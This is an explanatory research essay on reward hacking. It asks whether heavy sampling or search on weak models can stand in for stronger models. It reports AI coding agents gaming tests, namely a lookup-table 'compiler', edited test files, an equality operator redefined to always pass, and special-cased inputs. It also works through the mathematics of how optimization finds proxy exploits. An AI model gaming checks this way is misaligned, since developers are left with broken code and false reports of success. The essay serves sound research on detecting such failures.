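# Whether extra search and compute on a weak model can stand in for a stronger model's optimization

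## What it would mean for a weak model with more search to match a stronger one

Developers of AI systems can seldom directly measure what they want from a model, so they optimize something they can measure, such as the share of tests a program passes or the score a second model gives an answer. Reward hacking happens when a system raises the measured score without doing the job the score stands for. Some kinds of reward hacking may appear only in models more capable than today's. To study them early, researchers could optimize a weaker model far harder than anyone normally would and see how it goes wrong. This approach depends on the boosted weak model being a fair stand-in for the stronger one, which can mean more than one thing.

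For example, a developer might describe a program in words, give a coding model a suite of tests, and reward the model for each test its program passes. The model can earn the reward by solving the problem, but also by editing the tests or writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists these two shortcuts as test-oracle tampering and visible-test overfitting.

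The tests are the *proxy*, the measure that the optimization increases. The *true objective* is what the developer wants, a program that works. Nobody can fully observe whether a program works, so experiments approximate the true objective with a stricter evaluator that the model never sees. The *policy* is the model being optimized, treated as a probability distribution over its possible outputs. A *proxy exploit* is an output that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true objective.

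*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 programming tasks with visible and hidden tests. The visible tests exercise each feature alone, and the hidden ones combine the same features as a real user would. On the task of writing a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line hash table. Its "compiler" looked up the input and emitted code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run chose the hash table because it selected by visible score.

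An agent can exploit a proxy without intending to. On a database task, agents often wrote a separate handler for each kind of query, and the handlers could not share information. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate cheating, but it fits the definition of a proxy exploit as well as the hash table does.

Error in the proxy is not enough to cause trouble. If a proxy overstates the quality of every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out. Trouble requires a disagreement about order. Write P(π) for the average proxy score of a policy π and T(π) for its average true score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the pair of measures hackable if there are two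 policies π and π′ such that

P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth one point, but whose owner scores only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point on the proxy and 1 on the true objective, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 and 2. The paper also proves that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. Practically every useful proxy can therefore be exploited by some policy. The theorem doesn't establish which exploits a given optimizer will find, and weak and strong models may find different ones.

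### Why ordinary testing can miss the failure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such collapses. In the regressional variant, selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise, and in the causal variant, intervening on a measure can break its causal link to the goal. The other two variants, extremal and adversarial, are most relevant to models stronger than the ones at hand.

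In the extremal variant, selection moves the system into a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the simplest model, the goal equals M + x when the proxy M is at or below a threshold a, and M + y when M is above it. A tester who has only seen values below a can estimate x perfectly and still know nothing about y. Wind gauges, for instance, may read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance. The same failure can arise without a real threshold when someone fits a simple formula whose missing terms are small in the observed range and large outside it.

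In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals acts on its knowledge of the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include here the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A model trained on test scores looks closer to the cobra breeders than to an enemy with a prior agenda, although the line is blurry, and either kind of agent can do harm by steering into the extremal range. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, expected no adversarial effects in their experiments because their models were too weak to carry out such strategies, and they warned that their fitted curves may break down once models can. If they are right, heavy optimization pressure on a weak model might reproduce the extremal failures faithfully and still miss the adversarial ones.

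Testing ordinary outputs can miss an extremal failure. Suppose one output in a million lies beyond the threshold. A tester who inspects 10,000 ordinary outputs has about a 1% chance of seeing one, yet an optimizer that searches hard enough may return one every time. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that typical outputs avoid extremal failures and that the change in behaviour is sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate than plain noise.

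*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a change of this sort in a traffic simulation. The policy controlled a car joining a highway. The proxy was average speed, and the true objective included average commute time. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars on the main road kept their speed. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car never arrived. Extrapolating from the small networks' scores would not have revealed the new behaviour.

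Deliberately over-optimizing a weaker model is appealing because it pushes the model's outputs outside their typical range while people can still check them and do many runs. Researchers disagree about whether weak systems can provide any warning about stronger ones.

### Equal score, same exploits, equal damage

Anyone who reports that a boosted weak model "matches" a stronger one could be making any of three claims:

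- Equal score: the weak model reaches the same proxy score.
- Same exploits: it reaches that score by the same proxy exploits.
- Equal damage: it loses as much on the true objective.

In an invented example, two models each write a program that calculates tax on invoices, and 100 visible tests serve as the proxy. The models produce only three kinds of program.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Real invoices handled correctly | Weak model, share of attempts | Strong model, share of attempts |
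|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but incomplete | 80% | 80% | 99% | almost none |
| The same, plus stored answers for the 20 tests it fails | 100% | 80% | 1% | almost none |
| No tax calculation; alters the test runner to report passes | 100% | 0% | one in a trillion | almost all |

On single attempts the weak model averages 80.2% on the proxy. If it makes 500 attempts and we keep the one that passes the most tests, the chance that at least one contains stored answers is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the average proxy score rises to 99.9%. The strong model scores about 100% on a single attempt. The scores are practically equal, but the two models use different exploits. The weak model's program still handles 80% of real invoices, while the strong model's handles none. A researcher who watched only the weak model would see the proxy score rise by about 20 points with no loss on the true objective,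 and might reasonably conclude that the flaw in the tests is harmless.

More attempts would not fix this. After several trillion, the weak model will probably have altered the test runner at least once, but for every program that does this, it will also have produced ten billion that store the answers. Both kinds score 100%, so selection pressure on the proxy cannot favour one over the other, and a procedure that breaks ties at random will almost never return the exploit that the strong model uses.

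Real models also reach similar scores in different ways. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. GPT-5 used four methods, each accounting for more than 14% of its cheating. It edited tests, redefined the equality operator so that comparisons always returned true, counted calls to give different answers to the same input, and special-cased the test inputs. The Claude models edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. A developer who had studied only Opus 4.1 might make the test files read-only, which is effective against that model but leaves GPT-5 its other three methods. Because these are strong models from two companies, the comparison cannot show how exploits change with capability.

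*Kevin* (2025), an account of training models to write kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), comes closer to that. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the reference implementation it was supposed to replace. A stronger 32-billion-parameter model sometimes wrote kernels for the simple operations but left the ones worth optimizing, such as convolutions, to the original library. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's operators, which would presumably have stopped the smaller model's copying too. A narrower check, written only to catch wholesale copying, could easily have missed the larger model's partial solutions. These are observations from development, not a controlled comparison of the two sizes.

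In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models of varying capability all came close to a perfect visible score, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. Using a weak model in place of a stronger one may therefore lead us to overestimate the harm, as well as to underestimate it as in the invoice example.

### What a single number for optimization leaves out

A single scale would help in judging whether a small model with a lot of search matches a large model with little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a candidate in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure uses the probability that an outcome at least as good as the one the optimizer reached would have occurred without any optimization. The optimizer's power in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that probability. If only one random try in a million would do at least as well, the outcome represents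 about 20 bits.

If the weak model's ordinary output is the unoptimized baseline for the invoice program, and one attempt in a hundred passes every test, then a perfect score represents log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The program with stored answers and the one with the altered test runner both get 6.6 bits, because the formula uses only an outcome's rank on the proxy and the two programs tie. We can infer from equal bits only that the scores are equal, not which of the top-scoring outcomes the optimizer reached or whether that outcome involves exploits or damage.

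The number also doesn't measure how the optimizer reached the outcome. One reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that it ignores the number of trials. Another compared the task of outputting ten million identical bits with that of outputting ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings satisfy the first condition, so success represents 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code achieve it. The song represents fewer bits but seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really is harder for someone who tries strings at random against a black-box checker, and that a human finds it easy because the short program comes to mind without noticeable effort. A third reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so gains more optimization power than Einstein without becoming any cleverer. This case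 complicates the comparison of weak and strong models, because a piece of knowledge can produce an outcome that blind search would almost never reach.

Other scales have similar gaps. Pan and colleagues define optimization power as the range of policies that an agent can effectively search, and they treat model size, training steps, and the precision of actions and observations as all adding to it. This suits their purpose, but it assumes that a bigger network and a longer training run add to the same quantity, and whether they do is the question here. Another approach measures how far the optimized policy has moved from its starting policy, usually by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Wahi argues that distance alone cannot rank methods by their vulnerability, because a policy can move far in a direction where the evaluator stays accurate,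 or move very little and settle on a nearby exploit.

### Four ways of adding optimization

Sampling draws many outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Guided search uses the scores of earlier or partial attempts to decide what to try next. Additional training, usually reinforcement learning, changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more common. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and prompts, and divides the task into steps.

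A language model ordinarily assigns some positive probability to every allowed finite string, so a weak model could, strictly speaking, produce any written exploit. Wahi therefore distinguishes what a method can represent from what it will find within a practical budget. Sampling can only return what the model already produces at some rate, whereas training can make a practically inaccessible behaviour common. Scaffolding may change the problem itself. For example, if a new tool gives the model access to files that happen to contain the answer key, the extra score comes from that access.

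Even plain sampling can bring in new information when the model acts in the world. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that in WebGPT, a system that browsed the web to answer questions, the best of 64 samples outperformed the model trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggested that this might be because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

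## Best-of-n sampling and the exploits a model almost never produces

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to add optimization to a fixed model. It draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It can return an exploit only if the model produces it in at least one of the draws, and because the draws are independent, we can calculate how often that will happen.

### How many samples an exploit takes

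An exploit's *propensity*, p, is the probability that a model produces it on one attempt. The probability that none of n independent attempts contains the exploit is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small and n equals 1/p, this is about 63%.

The KL divergence of an optimized policy π from its starting policy π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words, we take the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, and average it over the outputs of the optimized policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

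Best-of-n moves a policy by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, though many papers state this bound as the exact distance. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and show that the actual distance can be smaller even when no two outputs share a score. Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a proxy that scores 1 higher. A policy that always returns 1 is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, so selection can never move it further than that, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws seldom repeat one, as with long answers.

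| Propensity of the exploit | Samples for a 63% chance of finding it | KL from the start, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 3.6 nats |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 12.8 nats |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 45.1 nats |

At a million samples per second, drawing the samples in the last row would take about three million years. The KL column makes the task look much easier because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 3.6 to 12.8 nats takes 10,000 times as many samples.

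Beirami and colleagues also derive the exact distribution of the returned output. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If all scores differ, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

because the best of n draws is at or below y only if all n draws are. For an exploit that outscores everything else, F is 1 and F⁻ is 1 − p, which gives back the formula we started with. No output can become more than n times as likely as it was, since best-of-n returns only what it has drawn, and n draws contain a given output with probability at most np.

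A close relative of best-of-n is to keep drawing until an output reaches a fixed score. If each draw succeeds with probability w, this takes 1/w draws on average, and Beirami and colleagues show that the KL is exactly ln(1/w). This is Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, in nats rather than bits. The 6.6 bits for a perfect score on the invoice program equal 4.6 nats, or an average of 100 attempts.

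### Equal distances from different starting points

KL measures how far a model has moved from its own starting policy, so two models can undergo the same amount of selection, have equal KL, and still differ greatly in how often they produce an exploit. Suppose an exploit gets the top score, and a strong model produces it on 1% of attempts while a weak model produces it on one attempt in 10²⁰. Best-of-100 moves each model by at most 3.6 nats, but it returns the exploit 63% of the time with the strong model and about once in 10¹⁸ runs with the weak one.

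To match the strong model's chance of producing an output in one attempt, the weak model needs at least as many samples as the ratio between the two models' probabilities of producing it. If the strong model uses an exploit 10% of the time and the weak model one time in a million, the weak model needs about 105,000 samples. For the altered test runner in the invoice example, the ratio was about a trillion. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, likewise note that n must be very large if the starting model is far less likely than the comparison model to produce good outputs.

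A better selection rule doesn't necessarily help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any procedure that may sample from a starting model and query an imperfect reward model. Let C be the ratio of a comparison model's probability for an output to the starting model's, averaged over the comparison model's outputs, and let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the starting model's outputs. For any such procedure, there are cases where its true reward is at least ¼√(Cε²) below the comparison model's. With C at 10,000 and ε² at 0.0001, the shortfall is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, and the shortfall may be much smaller on ordinary tasks. But it shows that a reward model can have a low average error on one model's outputs while providing little guidance about outputs that the model rarely produces.

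### Coverage and blind spots

We rarely know in advance how likely a model is to produce a particular exploit, especially one that nobody has seen. We have much better data on how often repeated sampling finds correct solutions. *Coverage* is the share of tasks on which at least one of n samples is correct.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models that are now old. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts, the share solved at least once rose to 56%, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

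Another finding seems even more encouraging for anyone who wants a weak model to stand in for a stronger one. Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples, and the curves for models from the same family had similar slopes but were shifted sideways. A sideways shift on a logarithmic axis means that the smaller model needs a constant multiple of the larger model's samples to match its coverage. If it needs 50 times as many samples to reach 10% coverage, it also needs about 50 times as many to reach 40%. This multiple would tell us how much extra sampling makes up for a smaller model, although it varies by task. For a fixed amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model always had higher coverage than the 70-billion one on three sets of mathematics problems, while the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming.

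I would not rely too heavily on this exchange rate, because it is an average over many tasks, and two models with equal coverage may have solved different problems. It also describes correct solutions, and exploits may not follow the same pattern. Sometimes extra sampling doesn't help at all. None of the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues guess that Pythia had seen less code in training. On a set of mathematics problems, however, repeated sampling raised the coverage of a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters from 0.27% to 57%. Only the final answer was checked, so presumably many of the correct answers were lucky, and I would not read the 57% as evidence that the model could solve most of the problems.

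The gains from extra attempts can level off early. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a recent small OpenAI model, on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 67.0% of the tasks with a single attempt. Eight attempts produced at least one correct patch on 79.0% of the tasks, and sixteen attempts did so on 79.2%.

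Their explanation separates two kinds of failure. Let q be the probability that one attempt solves a task, which varies from task to task. The average chance that k attempts all miss is

E[(1 − q)ᵏ] = B + Rₖ.

B, the blind spot, is the share of tasks for which q is zero. Rₖ is the share for which q is above zero but all k samples miss by chance. Drawing more samples shrinks Rₖ towards zero but doesn't change B.

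We can't infer the size of B from the plateau at 79%. In an invented example, a model solves 70% of tasks nine times in ten, 10% of them one time in five, and the remaining 20% once in a billion attempts. Its coverage is 65% with one sample, 78% with eight and almost 80% with sixteen. Coverage stays near 80% through the first million samples and passes 92% at a billion. The model has no true blind spot, but nobody with an ordinary budget could discover this. A task whose hidden tests wrongly reject correct patches would look much the same in the results. Sunkaraneni and colleagues therefore treat the failures that remain after k samples as an upper limit on the blind spot.

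A language model that gives every string some positive probability rarely has a strict blind spot, and its practical blind spots are events like the one-in-10²⁰ example above. This limits what a researcher can conclude from a search that finds nothing. If 10,000 samples contain no instance of an exploit, we can say with 95% confidence that the model's propensity for it is below about 3 in 10,000, but we have learned nothing about a stronger model's propensity.

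### Why an exploit is easier to select than a solution

A correct solution among the samples is useful only if something can pick it out. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a language model first reject bad patches and then compare the survivors in pairs, without access to the hidden tests. The selected patches solved 76.4% of tasks, recovering 78.3% of the gain from 67.0% to 79.0%. Of the tasks still unsolved, 89% had no correct patch among the eight, so the selector was responsible for only the other 11%.

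Selectors often do worse. With a different model's patches, which included a correct one on 79.2% of tasks, selection recovered only 24% of the possible gain. Letting the selector look at the code repository raised this to 40% for the same patches. In Brown and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44% between 100 and 10,000 samples. The accuracy of the answers chosen by voting or a reward model rose from 40.50% to 41.41% at best.

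Exploits avoid this difficulty because the proxy is the selector, and an exploit is by definition an output the proxy rates highly. If an exploit outscores every other output, best-of-n returns it the first time it appears, so coverage is the only limit. As n grows, the pool becomes more likely to contain both honest solutions and exploits, but picking out the honest ones still depends on the quality of the selector, whose mistakes favor the exploits.

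Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the result with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They let a reward model choose among up to 512 answers and checked the chosen answer against the correct one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. By the formula above, 512 samples amount to at most 5.2 nats. A developer could therefore have found serious flaws in this reward model with a small model and a modest amount of sampling, without waiting for a stronger model.

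Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. As a remedy, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then subtracted its prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar answers, from the reward model's score. Accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples was then 81.1%. On the harder tasks, ignoring the score and picking the answer with the smallest prediction error gave 22.1%, compared with 1.7% for the reward model alone. These results are good evidence that the unfamiliar answers caused the damage. They also suggest that filtering out unusual outputs improves results but hides the failures that a search for exploits is meant to find.

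The claim that only coverage limits an exploit needs a qualification when the proxy is a pass/fail test, because an exploit may tie with far more common outputs and almost never be returned. The altered test runner in the invoice example is such a case. To be returned often, an exploit must either beat the other outputs on the proxy or be common among those that tie for the top score.

### Weak models produce more accidental exploits

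Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what passes a flawed test when a weak model keeps trying until something does. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks whose original tests are sparse. They treated the original tests as the proxy and used much more thorough tests, which other researchers had written for the same tasks, as the stricter evaluator. They drew at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong.

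This result doesn't require weak models to be better than strong ones at fooling tests. A proxy's *false positive rate* is the probability that it accepts an output that fails the true objective. Suppose that on one task the tests accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. A strong model writes a correct program 80% of the time and a weak model 20%.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
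| Correct, and accepted | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong, but accepted | 1% | 4% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 1.2% | 16.7% |

The weak model can resample until a program passes, but only 83.3% of the programs that pass will be correct, however much computation it uses. A third model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will therefore remain more accurate. More generally, Stroebl and colleagues state that a weak model cannot catch up by resampling if its accuracy among accepted programs is below the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt. In their data, several models failed to match GPT-4o for this reason, even with unlimited resampling.

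This result differs from that of Brown and colleagues, who found that weak models with many samples outperformed GPT-4o, because the two groups counted different things. On the coding tasks, Brown and colleagues counted a program as solved if it passed the available tests, a criterion that Stroebl and colleagues question. When the checker is reliable, as with formal proofs, the ceiling disappears and more samples can make up for a weaker model.

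Wrong programs also do harm, so Stroebl and colleagues gave each accepted correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each accepted wrong one. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. Extra attempts become less worthwhile because the model solves the easy tasks in the first few, and a passing program is more likely to be wrong on the tasks that remain. The often-quoted advice to stop before ten attempts therefore depends on the penalty, since some models did better with many more attempts when the penalty was small. The experiments cover only coding tasks with human-written tests, and a few poorly tested tasks account for much of the effect.

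Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the wrong programs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, an error the original tests didn't check for. Another failed on an empty list, and another was too slow for large inputs. These are proxy exploits by our definition, but I will call them accidental exploits because they are ordinary bugs that the tests happened to miss.

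The useful quantity for comparing models is *exposure*, the rate at which the proxy rewards a failure. It equals the propensity of the failure multiplied by the false positive rate for that failure. Accidental exploits have a high propensity and a low false positive rate, because a weak model makes many mistakes and the tests miss a few. A weak model may almost never alter the test runner, but the proxy accepts this exploit every time. Most of the accepted failures sampled from a weak model will therefore be accidental exploits. A developer who used them to improve the tests would probably add cases with decimals, empty lists and large inputs, which is worth doing, but would have no particular reason to protect the test runner.

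### When selection ends up choosing error

A pass/fail check has a fixed threshold, so for a given task, the share of wrong outputs among those that pass doesn't depend on n. With a graded score, the score an output needs to be selected rises as we draw more samples. Whether quality also rises depends on how the proxy's largest errors are distributed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the proxy's error. They study how the average V of outputs scoring above a threshold t changes as t rises. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas a normal distribution is light-tailed.

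Suppose that V and X are independent. If X is heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average V of the accepted outputs returns to what it was with no selection at all. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If instead the tail of X falls off faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without bound. (Both results need some technical conditions on the shape of the tails.)

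This happens because an output can get a high score through either a high V or a large error, and selection favours whichever is less rare. In the following illustration, V has a standard normal distribution. In one case the error is also standard normal, and in the other it exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. We draw outputs until one scores above a threshold, which we set so that this takes the stated number of draws on average.

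| Average number of draws | KL from the start | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 nats | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 million | 13.8 nats | 3.5 | 0.03 |

With ten draws, the two proxies are practically indistinguishable, and the heavy-tailed one looks slightly better, so a developer who tested only ten draws would have no warning of the failure that appears with more. After a million draws, almost all the outputs that pass the heavy-tailed proxy's threshold do so because of one enormous error, and their true value is close to that of a random output. The KL is the same for both proxies.

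Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from a Llama 7B chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are too. Since sampling explores extreme tails poorly, they also ran a search that changed tokens one after another to raise Starling's score. The best text it found had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the Llama model, so best-of-n would never have found it. However, its score was not far above average, and a policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. They concluded that, as far as they could search, this reward model was not heavy-tailed enough for the catastrophic result to apply.

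The good result requires the error to be independent of the true value as well as light-tailed. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right but adds normally distributed noise with mean zero to mediocre ones. Extreme scores then come mostly from mediocre outputs with lucky errors, and strong selection drives the average true value back to zero. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence between error and true value probably explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true quality decline under optimization, although heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models could also explain it.

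These theorems depend on the tail over the starting policy's outputs, and another policy may have a different tail. There is tentative evidence of this in Starling's scores, which looked roughly normal on the Llama model's texts but were ambiguous on random tokens, where an outlier could indicate a heavy tail. If a stronger model regularly writes a kind of text that a weaker one almost never does, the same proxy may have light-tailed errors on the weaker model's outputs and heavy-tailed errors on the stronger model's.

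## Tree search and evolutionary search

Best-of-n sampling scores an output only when it is complete, so an attempt that nearly succeeds does not help the next one. Guided search builds on the best partial or earlier attempts. This can reduce the compute needed to find an exploit by a factor of billions, provided that the proxy's score rises as attempts get closer to the exploit.

*Beam search* builds outputs one step at a time. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used it on mathematics problems in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*. A language model first proposes N opening steps, and a process reward model scores them by estimating how likely each unfinished solution is to reach the right answer. In each round, the search keeps the best N/M candidates (four if N is 16 and M is 4), has the language model write M continuations of each, and scores the N new candidates.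 Best-of-n is beam search with only one step (*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, 2026).

*Monte Carlo tree search*, which game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use, can also return to a branch that looked poor at first. In each round it follows a path down the tree of possible moves, favoring moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. It adds a new position at the end of the path, estimates that position's value, and updates the average value of every move that led there. After a set number of rounds, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

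*Evolutionary search* works on complete candidates. It keeps a population of them, picks parents with a preference for high scorers, changes or combines the parents to make offspring, scores the offspring, and discards the lowest scorers. Classical versions make the changes at random, while recent systems use a language model to write them.

### A twelve-step exploit

Suppose an exploit takes 12 correct steps in a row, with ten options at each step. There are 10¹² possible sequences, so a model that picks at random needs about 10¹² attempts. If every correct step raises the score, the search can try the ten options for the first step, keep the one that helps, and move on to the next, which takes at most 120 trials. If only the finished exploit raises the score, a sequence with 11 correct steps gets the same score as one with none, so the search again needs about 10¹² attempts.

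A model that understands the task better might choose the right option half the time. It would then get all 12 right with probability (1/2)¹², so it would need about 4,096 attempts without intermediate feedback. Its advantage over picking at random is only a factor of five at each step, but over 12 steps this compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million.

Most real proxies probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the score rises only after every k correct steps. The search then has to solve 12/k blocks in sequence, guessing each block as a whole. On average, this takes (12/k) × 10ᵏ trials with the model that guesses and (12/k) × 2ᵏ with the better one.

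| Correct steps before the score rises | Trials, model right 10% of the time | Trials, model right 50% of the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 24 | 5 |
| 2 | 600 | 24 | 25 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 32 | 125 |
| 6 | 2 million | 128 | 15,625 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 4,096 | 244 million |

The extra search the weaker model needs depends on how many steps it must take without feedback, not on the exploit's total length. If the score rises every three steps, the weaker model needs 125 times as much search as the stronger one, whether the exploit takes 12 steps or 120.

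The example assumes that the score never ranks a wrong step above the right one. When it does, the search follows the wrong step, and widening the beam may not be enough to fix this. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which beam search fails unless its width grows exponentially with the number of steps. In one case with 40 steps, a beam of 500,000 candidates would still be too narrow.

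### How much search replaces training in a board game

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far search can make up for less training in the two-player board game Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models, ranging from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He then had models trained on a 9×9 board play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a model reach the same playing strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, until the tree was down to a single position.

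At this rate, a model with a hundredth of the training compute needs about 225 times as much search. The largest trees Jones tested would make up for a roughly 200-fold difference in training. Each model's strength also levelled off as its tree grew, so the rate may not hold far beyond that range.

Jones found that a Hex agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The same odds hold in a game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. He suggests that Hex might reduce to picking the best strategy from a pool that grows with compute, though he concedes the match could be a coincidence. If he is right, training and search both amount to more draws, so it would not be surprising that one can replace the other. Jones had also thought that sudden jumps in strength might indicate that a model had achieved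 a key insight, but he saw none. He cautions that their absence could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

Hex is a favourable case for search. The program has the exact rules, so it can play out any line of moves without error. Winning is also what the designer wants, so there is no gap between the measure and the goal for the search to exploit. A language model looking for flaws in a test suite has neither advantage. Even in Hex, two agents of equal strength may use different strategies.

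### Exchange rates for language models

Snell and colleagues gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 extra computation for each answer and compared it with a model about 14 times larger, at the same total compute. The smaller model often did better on easy and intermediate questions. On the hardest questions, extra computation helped it very little, and training a larger model used the compute better. The larger model also compared more favorably when the developer expected to answer many questions relative to the amount of training. Snell and colleagues graded difficulty by how often the smaller model solved a question in 2,048 attempts, so the "easy" questions are those it already tended to answer correctly.

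Results from evolutionary search are similar. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator score them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran it on 67 mathematical problems. On a fairly simple one, they compared a strong language model with a much smaller one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The small model needed about twice as many calls, so it was far cheaper overall. They report that the ratio of calls tends to grow with difficulty. On a harder problem, which involves finding small sets of points with a certain geometric property, the cheap model did not find the most elaborate constructions.

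It might have reached them with a larger budget, but the result fits the pattern in the table above, where the same weaker model needs five times as much search on one problem and thousands of times as much on another. Information can matter more than either kind of compute. On a two-dimensional version of the harder problem, AlphaEvolve found only mediocre constructions until Georgiev and colleagues told it that a much better size was possible. It then immediately began to find better ones.

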